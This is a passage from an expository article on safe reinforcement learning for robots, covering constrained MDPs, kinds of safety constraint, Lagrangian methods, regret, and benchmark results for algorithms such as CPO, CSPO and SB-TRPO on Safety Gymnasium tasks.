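# Safety constraints in learned robot behaviour: task performance, suboptimality bounds and physical safety

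## How safety and suboptimality are defined for a learning robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers have used this method to teach robots to walk, handle objects and fly. Outside a simulator, some of the trials are dangerous, and so is some of the behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning addresses these dangers, mostly by restricting what the robot may do. Restrictions often make the robot slower or less successful at its task, and much of the research concerns how large that loss is and whether it is larger than necessary.

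A robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, such as its joint angles, its speed and the position of nearby obstacles. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the *reward* is the score that follows each step. A *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. The *return* is the total reward over a run, or episode. Designers often multiply the reward at step *t* by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the *discount factor* γ is a number a little below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the random variation between runs.

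### Separating safety from reward

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract from the robot's reward when they happen. Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). First, a designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe policy by the end of training does not limit unsafe behaviour during training.

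Newer experiments support the first reason, though in a milder form. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to squat without letting its base sink below 0.4 metres. A fixed penalty gave about the same safety and performance as their constrained method when they chose its weight well. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. In a drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

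The alternative is to keep two accounts. Alongside the reward, the designer records a *safety cost* at each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and sets a *safety budget*, the largest total safety cost that the policy may run up. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward *r*, the cost *c*, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states. The task is to solve

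$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, *d* is the budget and 𝔼 is the average over runs.

Critics reply that the problem remains, because someone still has to write the cost function and may leave out a hazard. Ray and colleagues accept that such errors can make a robot unsafe, but argue that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is building. That seems right, but every guarantee about a CMDP applies to the recorded cost, and so covers harm only to the extent that the cost includes it.

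### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes. The fast route has an average return of 10 and a 5% chance of collision. The slow route has an average return of 6 and no chance of collision. There is no discounting. A collision ends the run and adds a safety cost of 1, so a policy's expected cost is its collision rate.

Without a constraint, the best policy always takes the fast route. If the robot takes that route in a share *q* of its runs, its average return is 6 + 4*q* and its collision rate is 0.05*q*. A budget of 0.01, or one collision per hundred runs, therefore limits *q* to 0.2. The best policy within this budget takes the fast route at random in one run out of five and earns 6.8 on average. Such mixed policies are normal in the theory. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that an optimal policy may have to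 randomise between a few deterministic ones to use up the budget exactly.

Over a thousand runs, this robot takes the fast route about 200 times and collides about ten times, a collision rate of about 1%, which is within its budget. But anyone who meets it on the fast route faces a 5% risk, because the 1% average includes all the runs when the robot was somewhere else.

### Expected cost, probability of failure and hard constraints

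A limit on expected cost permits individual accidents, and can even permit a violation on every run. If the limit is five unsafe steps per run, a robot that scrapes a shelf for three steps on every run complies. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make this their main criticism of the CMDP in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

They prefer to limit the probability of failure. Their definition calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

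$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

so that at most a fraction δ of runs may contain any unsafe step at all. In the two-route example this comes to the same thing as the expected-cost limit, since no run can have more than one collision. Once unsafe steps can pile up, the two limits come apart. Take one policy that strays into a forbidden zone in 1% of its runs and stays there for 50 steps, and another that strays in for a single step in half of its runs. Both average 0.5 unsafe steps per run, yet their failure probabilities are 1% and 50%.

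The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at δ guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. A limit on the failure probability does not guarantee that the cap is met, and the cap can be far stricter than necessary. The policy that fails in 1% of its runs satisfies a 1% probability limit, but it has fifty times as many unsafe steps as the cap would allow. Chen and colleagues proved that, for long runs, using the cap reduces the return by at most about δ times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, a measure of how hard the constraint is to meet. Practitioners still tend to use the cap. The method of Mestres and colleagues can handle a probability limit directly, but a signal that indicates only whether the whole run was safe tended to stall learning, so they trained their robots on a smoothed version of the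 cap instead.

It also matters whether a stated probability refers to a step or to a run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint for each time step. The humanoid policies just mentioned act 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, or 500 steps per episode. If each step were safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, about 39% of episodes would contain a violation.

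A *hard constraint* must hold on every run. In the example, it rules out the fast route and leaves a return of 6. One such constraint is that an arm must never exceed a certain speed near a person. Designers often enforce these rules with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. Brunke and colleagues rank hard constraints as the highest of three safety levels, followed by probabilistic constraints and then soft ones, which include penalties and expected-cost limits. They add that any such guarantee depends on the assumptions built into the problem. A hard constraint proved for a model of the robot holds for the real machine only if the model's errors stay within the limits the proof allows for.

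Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a finer division into seven common formulations. These differ in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step, whether it holds on average or with certainty, and whether the threshold changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. They found that two general formulations can replace the others, either exactly or as a conservative approximation. The coarser distinction matters most for reading experimental results, because a paper that reports "constraint satisfied" has usually shown that an average stayed under a budget.

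### Three measures of performance

"Suboptimal" can mean several things for a constrained robot, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *performance loss from the constraint* is the return of the best unrestricted policy minus the return of the best policy that meets the safety requirement. In the example, it is 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 under the 1% budget and 4 under the hard constraint. No learning algorithm can reduce this loss, because it depends only on the task and the requirement.

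The *suboptimality gap* is the return of the best policy that meets the requirement minus the return of the policy the robot has learned. If the robot takes the fast route only one time in ten, its return is 6.4 and its gap is 6.8 − 6.4 = 0.4. Its full shortfall against the unrestricted optimum is 3.2 + 0.4 = 3.6. Theorems about "near-optimal" safe learning bound only the gap and not the 3.2 lost to the requirement itself, so a robot can be provably near-optimal and still do its job much worse than an unconstrained one. A policy that ignores the budget and always takes the fast route has a negative gap, 6.8 − 10 = −3.2, so the gap means little until we know whether the policy is safe.

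A *performance floor* reverses the problem. The designer fixes a minimum return and minimises something else. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses a floor to secure task success while minimising control effort, because jerky commands waste energy and wear out the hardware. This makes good sense for effort, but when the designer minimises risk instead, the task comes first and people bear whatever risk remains. In the two-route example, a floor of 9 forces the robot to take the fast route three times in four, so its collision rate cannot fall below 3.75%.

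| Requirement | Share of runs on the fast route | Collision rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 10 |
| Return of at least 9 | 75% | 3.75% | 9 |
| Collision rate of at most 1% | 20% | 1% | 6.8 |
| No collisions | 0% | 0% | 6 |

Some older work went further and defined safety as achieving a minimum return. Ray and colleagues reject that definition because it confuses how well a robot does its task with how safely it does it. Their objection does not apply to a minimum return used alongside a separately recorded safety cost, though the minimum still determines whether return or safety takes priority when they conflict.

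### Lagrangian relaxation

Most algorithms for CMDPs do not handle the constraint directly. They go back to a penalty and let the algorithm find its weight. The weight is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward *r* − λ*c*, since the term λ*d* is the same for every policy. After each round of learning the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

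$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with η as the step size. The multiplier goes up while the policy is over budget and comes down when the policy has room to spare.

In the example, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05λ after the penalty and the slow route is worth 6, so they are equal at λ = 80. This is also the rate at which performance improves as the safety constraint is loosened. As the budget *d* rises from zero to 5%, the best achievable return is 6 + 80*d*, so each percentage point of permitted collision risk adds 0.8 to the return. Above 5%, the constraint would no longer bind and the multiplier would be zero.

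Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that solving the problem through multipliers gives the same optimal value as solving it directly, provided that the rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. For any multiplier λ, the highest value of *L* is an upper limit on what a compliant policy can earn, and the lowest of these limits is the true optimum. In the example here, the fast route does best at λ = 50, where *L* is 10 − 50 × 0.04 = 8. The slow route does best at λ = 100, where *L* is 6 + 100 × 0.01 = 7. At λ = 80 both routes give 6.8, the constrained optimum. The proof relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed so that their returns and costs mix in the same proportion. It follows that each equal cut in the budget lowers the best return by at least as much as the cut before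 it.

Even the right value of λ may not determine the right policy, however. At λ = 79 the learner always goes fast, and at 81 it always goes slow. At 80 every mixture of the two scores the same, so the penalised problem does not single out one run in five. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do so.

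In practice, the multiplier oscillates. With η = 100 and λ starting at 79.5, the robot takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 0.04, which raises the multiplier to 83.5. Four slow runs, each 0.01 under budget, bring it back down to 79.5, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the robot takes the fast route one time in five, which is the correct proportion, but whenever training stops, the final policy is either always fast or always slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed continuing the updates after training, with the multiplier as an extra input to the policy. They proved that the robot's long-run average then meets the requirement and that its return is close to the optimum.

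### Safety during training, and regret

These swings matter a great deal if the robot is learning on a real floor, but little in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. A safety requirement on the deployed robot applies only to the final policy, whereas safety during training requires that *J*<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>n</sub>) ≤ *d* for the policy π<sub>n</sub> of every episode *n*. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may break the constraint before that.

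The standard measure of how well learning goes along the way is *regret*, the suboptimality gap added up over all episodes:

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big),$$

where π\* is the best policy that meets the requirement. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, attach to this sum the condition that every π<sub>n</sub> stays within budget, because poor performance during learning is tolerable and a breach of safety is not. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero.

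Without that condition, regret can be badly misleading. The robot with the swinging multiplier has a gap of −3.2 on its fast run and 0.8 on each of the four slow ones, so the gaps cancel (−3.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 0). Its constraint violations also cancel (0.04 − 4 × 0.01 = 0). Judged by these sums, the robot learns perfectly, although in every fifth episode it follows a policy with five times the permitted risk. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this measure weak regret and replace it with strong regret, which adds up only the positive gaps and violations. Each five-episode cycle then adds 3.2 to the total for lost return and 0.04 to the total for violations. By adding a regularising term that damps the swings, they obtained the first efficient Lagrangian-type algorithm whose strong regret grows slowly, for problems with a finite number of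 states and actions.

Strong regret still concerns averages. A robot that randomly chooses its speed before each run, with a one in five chance of going fast, has zero strong regret but collides as often as a robot that goes fast every fifth run. Strong regret does rule out long unsafe phases in the middle of training, when a real learner with a slowly changing multiplier would cause damage.

A robot also has to estimate its collision rate from limited experience, so it needs a margin to stay within the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) meets a strict standard, with no violation by the final policy, by tightening the constraint during the calculation. A delivery robot that aims for 0.8% instead of 1% earns 6.64, and the 0.16 it gives up is a suboptimality gap caused by the margin. Ruling out violations also takes more data. For *S* states, *A* actions,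 runs of *H* steps and a permitted error ε, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the experience needed is of the order of *SAH*³/ε² if small violations are acceptable, which is no more than an unconstrained learner needs. If they are not, it is of the order of *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is how far the safest policy stays below the budget. If the slow route is the safest policy, ζ equals the budget itself, so halving the budget quadruples the experience needed.

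A robot that starts with no prior knowledge still cannot be guaranteed to stay safe while it learns. Vignola and colleagues point out that without some assumption about how the robot and its surroundings behave, no policy can count as safe, including the first one the robot tries. Their own guarantee requires a rough model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that stays under the safety budget, with a margin, in every environment consistent with the model and its error limit. A simulator or earlier recordings can supply both.

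## Simulated robots with a safety budget: Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Researchers test most constrained learning algorithms in simulators, where a robot can collide with things repeatedly without causing damage. To compare algorithms, they need shared tasks in which safety and performance conflict. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built such a set, Safety Gym, in 2019. Jiaming Ji and colleagues later took it over and extended it as Safety Gymnasium.

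### Robots, tasks and scores

In the navigation tasks, a small wheeled or sliding robot ("Car" or "Point") moves around a flat area with hazards, which it detects with a simulated distance sensor. In Goal, it must reach a marked spot; in Button, press the right button; in Push, move an object to a target; and in Circle, travel around a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. Higher difficulty levels add more hazards. In the velocity tasks, robots such as a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit.

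*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) lists the events that count as violations in its tasks: touching a hazard, displacing one, leaving the safe region and going too fast. Each step with a violation usually counts as 1 against the safety budget. The usual budget is 25 per episode, which allows roughly 25 unsafe steps. The reward increases slightly when the robot moves towards the goal and decreases when it moves away, so a negative return means that the robot has mostly moved away from the goal.

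The simulator rearranges the hazards and goals at random before every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one path. Ray and colleagues ran ordinary algorithms with no safety constraint to confirm that doing the task well does not automatically make the robot safe. They recommended three scores: the return of the final policy, its safety cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. The third score matters because two algorithms can end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of collisions.

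### How Constrained Policy Optimization works

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the best-known algorithm for these tasks, before the benchmark existed. CPO aims to keep every policy within the budget during training, not only the final one. It changes the policy in small steps and, before each step, checks the new policy's predicted safety cost against the budget.

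1. The robot runs its current policy π<sub>k</sub> for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
2. From these records the algorithm estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much more return the action leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way.
3. It looks for the new policy π with the highest average advantage, subject to two limits:

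$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

4. Because the network has thousands of weights, the algorithm solves a simplified version, treating the reward and the cost as straight-line functions of the weights.
5. It then tests the proposed step on the recorded data and shortens it until the estimates meet both limits.
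6. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most.

The first limit in step 3 keeps the predicted cost within the budget *d*. The second defines a *trust region* by capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> at δ over the states the robot visited. This divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ.

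The trust region is necessary because the prediction relies on old data. The expectations average over the states that the old policy visited, but a new policy may go elsewhere. If it turns left where the old one went straight, the robot may meet hazards that do not appear in the records at all. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

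Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy rather than the old one choose a single action. Any excess does not build up from one update to the next, because each update that can meet the limits uses *d* itself as its target.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε, which is too loose to guarantee much. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot that is unsafe at every step of an endless run incurs a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the maximum possible. Once ε exceeds about 0.07, the bound allows more cost than that. A single state can raise ε above this value, such as one where the new policy steers into a hazard that the old policy avoided.

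Most of this comes from the factor of 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, a policy is effectively optimised over about 100 steps. Small changes in its actions add up over those steps, and so do the differences in where the robot ends up. Shrinking the trust region helps only slowly, because the permitted excess falls with the square root of δ. Reducing that excess from 1,400ε to ε would require a δ about two million times smaller, and learning would practically stop. Achiam and colleagues had a stricter update that guarantees both safety and steady improvement, but set it aside because its steps would be too small.

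Even this bound applies only if the algorithm solves the problem in step 3 exactly. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) give three reasons why it does not: the estimates come from a limited sample of runs, the straight-line approximation is inexact, and the algorithm only approximates the inverse of a very large matrix.

In experiments, CPO did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot, an ant and a simple humanoid to run in a circle wider than the permitted zone. The point robot and the ant also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the point-robot tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. They then added a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which removed nearly all of the remaining excess. A fixed penalty was far harder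 to tune. For the ant in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

### Why multiplier methods swing around the budget

The main alternative is to adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. Achiam and colleagues gave a multiplier method the same trust region as CPO and found that it usually ended within the budget but often exceeded it earlier in training. The clearest case was the ant, which stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. It then went well over the limit, because the penalty that had been sufficient for a slow ant was too weak for a fast one. Starting with a very high multiplier kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

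These swings happen because the multiplier lags behind the cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost has risen to 40. The multiplier grows as long as the cost is above 25, so it peaks just as the cost returns to 25. The penalty is then at its strongest even though the cost is back within budget, and it pushes the cost well below 25. The multiplier falls only once the cost is below 25, and by the time the penalty is weak enough for the robot to pursue reward again, it is too weak to stop the next rise.

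Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, measured how long such excursions over the budget last, in epochs of 20,000 simulated steps. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the widely used learning algorithm PPO, took an average of 7.1 epochs (about 142,000 steps) to return to the budget in Point Goal and 14.0 epochs with the ant.

Despite this weakness, the multiplier methods did better than CPO in a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues tested CPO alongside PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO, each with and without multipliers, and were surprised by CPO's poor performance. CPO probably did worse because it calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. If its estimates are slightly too optimistic, it repeats the error each time, whereas a multiplier keeps growing until the measured cost comes down.

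The newer results fit this explanation, though CPO looks less weak in them. Belouadah and colleagues used a budget of 25. CPO reached 26.9 in Point Goal, 27.4 in Car Goal and 33.3 in Car Button, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 22.0, 26.8 and 25.8. On the ant and the humanoid, CPO stayed well inside the budget and earned only 2–3% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian.

### Correcting an excess according to its steepness

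CSPO, the algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget. The size of the correction depends on the slope ‖∇*g*‖, which measures how sharply the cost responds to a change in the network's weights. If the policy exceeds the budget by *g*, the shortest step back has length *g*/‖∇*g*‖. An excess of 10 needs a step of 2 where the slope is 5, but only 0.2 where the slope is 50. A method that ignores the slope tends to overshoot where the slope is steep and recover slowly where it is shallow.

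In effect, CSPO replaces the multiplier λ with

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(g,0)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. (The working version adds a small constant to the denominator.) When the policy is within budget the extra term vanishes, so CSPO leaves the reward update alone, and the solutions of the original problem remain solutions of the modified one.

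Belouadah and colleagues trained agents with this method for 10 million steps on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25. In Point Goal, the method achieved a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lagrangian achieved a reward of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. With the humanoid, it achieved a reward of 6,497 at a cost of 18.0, compared with 6,415 at a cost of 25.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. It also recovered from violations faster, taking 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 in Point Goal and 5.2 instead of 14.0 with the ant.

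CSPO's gain in recovery time is more convincing than its gain in return. In Point Goal, APPO, an earlier method that adds a penalty without adjusting for slope, had a return of 23.1 at a cost of 24.3, and the uncertainty ranges of APPO and CSPO overlap. However, APPO recovered faster than CSPO on the ant, the humanoid and the half-cheetah. CSPO's best results also depended on choosing α by type of task, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. An automatic rule for α controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

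### Learning with a budget of zero

A budget of 25 makes sense for wear or energy use, but Kanwar and colleagues argue that the budget for collisions with people should be zero because no collision is acceptable. With a zero budget, the multiplier can grow but never shrink, since it shrinks only when the cost is below the budget and the cost can't be negative. The theorem by Paternain and colleagues that justifies multipliers also no longer applies, because it requires some policy with a cost strictly below the budget. The analysis of CSPO has the same requirement.

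CPO has a different problem when the budget is zero. Almost any policy that moves about exceeds the budget, so the algorithm spends much of its time in step 6, reducing cost without regard to reward. The resulting robot often avoids hazards by hardly attempting the task. Any improvement at the task would then raise the cost slightly at first, which the constraint forbids.

SB-TRPO, the algorithm of Kanwar and colleagues, asks for less safety progress per update and uses the remaining freedom for the task. It calculates two steps inside the same trust region: Δ<sub>r</sub>, which increases the return most, and Δ<sub>c</sub>, which reduces the cost most. It then takes the mixture

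$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c$$

with the smallest μ that still achieves a fixed fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction. Kanwar and colleagues set β to 0.75. If the safest step would cut the cost by 4 and the best reward step would raise it by 2, the mixture has to cut it by 3, which gives μ = 5/6. If the reward step alone already cut the cost by 3, μ would be zero. With β = 1 the idealised update is the same as CPO's. For small enough steps and exact gradients, the mixture always reduces cost, and it does not reduce the return unless the two goals pull in opposing directions.

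They trained twelve algorithms for 20 million steps each on eight tasks. They used the hardest level for navigation and a budget of zero throughout. The table covers three of the tasks.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Safety cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| | CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
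| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| | CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Hopper Velocity | SB-TRPO | 860 | under 0.001 | 100% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 890 | 2.9 | 58% |
| | CPO | 880 | 0 | 100% |

In Car Circle, SB-TRPO is as safe as CPO and gets almost eight times the reward, so CPO's caution there was largely unnecessary. The two perform equally well on the hopper. In Point Goal, SB-TRPO makes some progress on the task, but nearly a third of its episodes contain a violation, and CPO is clearly safer. When Kanwar and colleagues varied β between 0.6 and 0.9 on two of the hard tasks, the resulting policies traded reward for safety almost linearly. The designer still has to choose β, much like a penalty weight, although 0.75 worked reasonably well on every task.

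In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) also aim to approach safety gradually instead of forcing each policy inside the limit at once. Their method first solves for improved action probabilities that are guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, without regard to what the network can represent. It then trains the network to imitate this solution. They report greater stability early in training, when the policy does not yet know where the constraint boundaries are, and returns and safety comparable to or better than those of highly tuned competing methods.

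The two-stage idea has a long history in machine learning. Zhang and colleagues applied it to learning with a safety budget and showed what the ideal solution looks like for CPO's problem. That solution multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\!\big((A_r-\nu A_c)/\lambda\big),$$

where ν is the weight on cost and λ here controls how strongly the policy changes. Actions that bring reward become more likely and actions that bring cost become less likely. A guarantee for the first stage carries over to the robot only as far as the network copies the solution accurately, and small copying errors matter most where a slightly different action means a collision.

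### The safety paradox

All these algorithms have to estimate how dangerous a situation is, and they learn this from violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes its estimate of danger worse and the policy less safe. Learning from reward alone doesn't have this problem, because a robot that finds more reward also gets more data about where reward is.

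Their argument concerns a function *F*(*s*) that is close to 1 if a violation is imminent and close to 0 if it is far off:

$$F(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation. Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the relative error when the algorithm estimates *F* by averaging over sample runs. This bound grows with both the mean and the variance of *N*. A safer policy obviously takes longer to reach a violation, and their second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the variance rises too.

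They illustrate this with a robot on a line that moves one step towards a hazard with probability *p* and one step away otherwise. Suppose the hazard is 10 steps away. At *p* = 0.9 the robot reaches it after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. At *p* = 0.6 it takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. (The published formula for the variance contains the square of the distance where it should have the distance itself, but the variance rises either way.)

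However, the bound greatly exaggerates the effect. With 100 sample runs and γ = 0.97, the discount factor that Yang and colleagues used for cost, the bound rises from about 2% to over 500% between the two policies. The typical size of the actual error, which can be calculated exactly in this example, rises from about 0.8% to 6%. The second theorem covers only states from which a violation will eventually happen and in which the robot is at least as likely to approach the hazard as not, so it doesn't apply to a policy that reliably keeps the robot away from the hazard. The theorems therefore make the paradox plausible, but the evidence that it matters in practice comes from the experiments.

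Yang and colleagues address this by training a second policy to break the constraint. It has to stay close to the main policy so that it finds violations the main policy might plausibly commit. Once more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount of data stays the same. The algorithm then reweights the data by how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions. Without this correction, the main policy would learn the risks of the second policy's behaviour instead of its own.

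The tests covered 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at the middle difficulty level and a cost limit of zero. In most tasks, the second policy raised the share of violations in the stored data about tenfold, from under 1%. In the four tasks where estimated danger was compared with actual outcomes, the errors clustered much more tightly around zero. In Point Goal, the cost fell from 0.61 to 0.09 unsafe steps per episode, while the return fell from 26.5 to 25.8. On the humanoid, the cost fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and the return from 5,351 to 5,270. In Point Push, the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but results varied so much between training runs that this may be due to chance.

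These comparisons, in which only the second policy differs, are the best evidence for the remedy. The lead over older algorithms is harder to interpret. CPO reached a return of just 1.5 in Point Goal at a cost of 0.90, but training lasted only 2 million steps, and CPO discards its data after each update while the new method reuses it. A modern learner that also reuses data, with a plain fixed penalty, reached a return of 24.7 at a cost of 0.58. Much of the improvement in return therefore seems to come from better learning in general, not better handling of the constraint.

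Kanwar and colleagues independently found something similar to the paradox. SB-TRPO normally has no *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and cost. When they added one, the return in Point Goal rose from 2.4 to 5.0 and the cost from 18 to 25. They attribute this to the critic learning quickly about frequent rewards and slowly about rare accidents, which biases the updates towards risk. But removing the critics from CPO made no clear difference, so the effect depends on the algorithm.

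The remedy is only for simulators, as Yang and colleagues say, because a policy trained to cause violations would cause real collisions on a real robot. The method also needs careful tuning. When they let the second policy diverge too far from the main one, the cost in Car Push rose more than twentyfold and the return fell almost to zero.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The usual safety cost does not measure force. In the navigation tasks, many hazards are just marked areas of floor that the second policy of Yang and colleagues drives through, and the boundary in the original circle task has no physical wall either. Each step inside a hazard counts the same at any speed, so the cost gives a robot no incentive to slow down before a contact it can't avoid. When a real arm is next to a person, the force of the contact largely determines whether anyone gets hurt.

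The standard tasks also leave out delay. The robot acts on its current situation and its commands take effect at once, whereas real sensors, computers and motors all add lag. A robot moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres if it reacts a tenth of a second late. Policies that maximise return tend to pass as close to hazards as the budget allows, which leaves little room for this extra distance.

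A policy can meet the customary budget on average and still spend many steps in violation in some episodes. In the Point Goal results above, SB-TRPO has an average cost of 18, which would satisfy a budget of 25. Yet 32% of its episodes contain a violation, and those episodes must average about 56 unsafe steps each.

It is less clear how much performance a robot has to give up when the budget falls from 25 to zero. Nobody knows the best safe policy for these tasks, so neither the performance loss from the constraint nor the suboptimality gap can be measured directly. But the best safe policy must earn at least as much as any safe policy already found. On the half-cheetah with a budget of 25, the highest return Belouadah and colleagues recorded within the budget was 2,871, using Zhang and colleagues' algorithm. CSPO earned 2,008, so its suboptimality gap was at least 863. Yang and colleagues'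 policy earned 2,832 on the same task with no recorded violations, about 1% below the best result with the looser budget. On this task, the choice of algorithm affected the return far more than the budget did.

For the humanoid, by contrast, the best return within a budget of 25 was 6,497, and the nearly violation-free policy scored 5,270, or 19% less. That policy had trained for only a fifth as many steps, so some of the difference may come from incomplete training.

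## A robot arm and a quadruped trained to a minimum level of task success

The algorithms tested in Safety Gymnasium limit the safety cost and maximise return within that limit. In 2019, Steven Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind did the reverse in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, setting a minimum level of task performance and minimising control effort subject to it. They wanted to prevent bang-bang control, in which a robot that learns from task reward alone switches its motors between full power forwards and full power backwards many times a second.

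### Enforcing a performance floor

If the cost *c* now stands for control effort, the problem is

$$\min_\pi J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi)\ge \bar R,\qquad \bar R=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma},$$

where *r̄* is the minimum average reward per step. With γ = 0.99, a floor of 0.9 per step is a discounted return of 90. The Lagrangian version maximises

$$\lambda\,\big(J_r(\pi)-\bar R\big)-J_c(\pi).$$

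The multiplier λ is now the weight on the task. It rises while the robot's task success is below the required minimum and falls once it is above that minimum.

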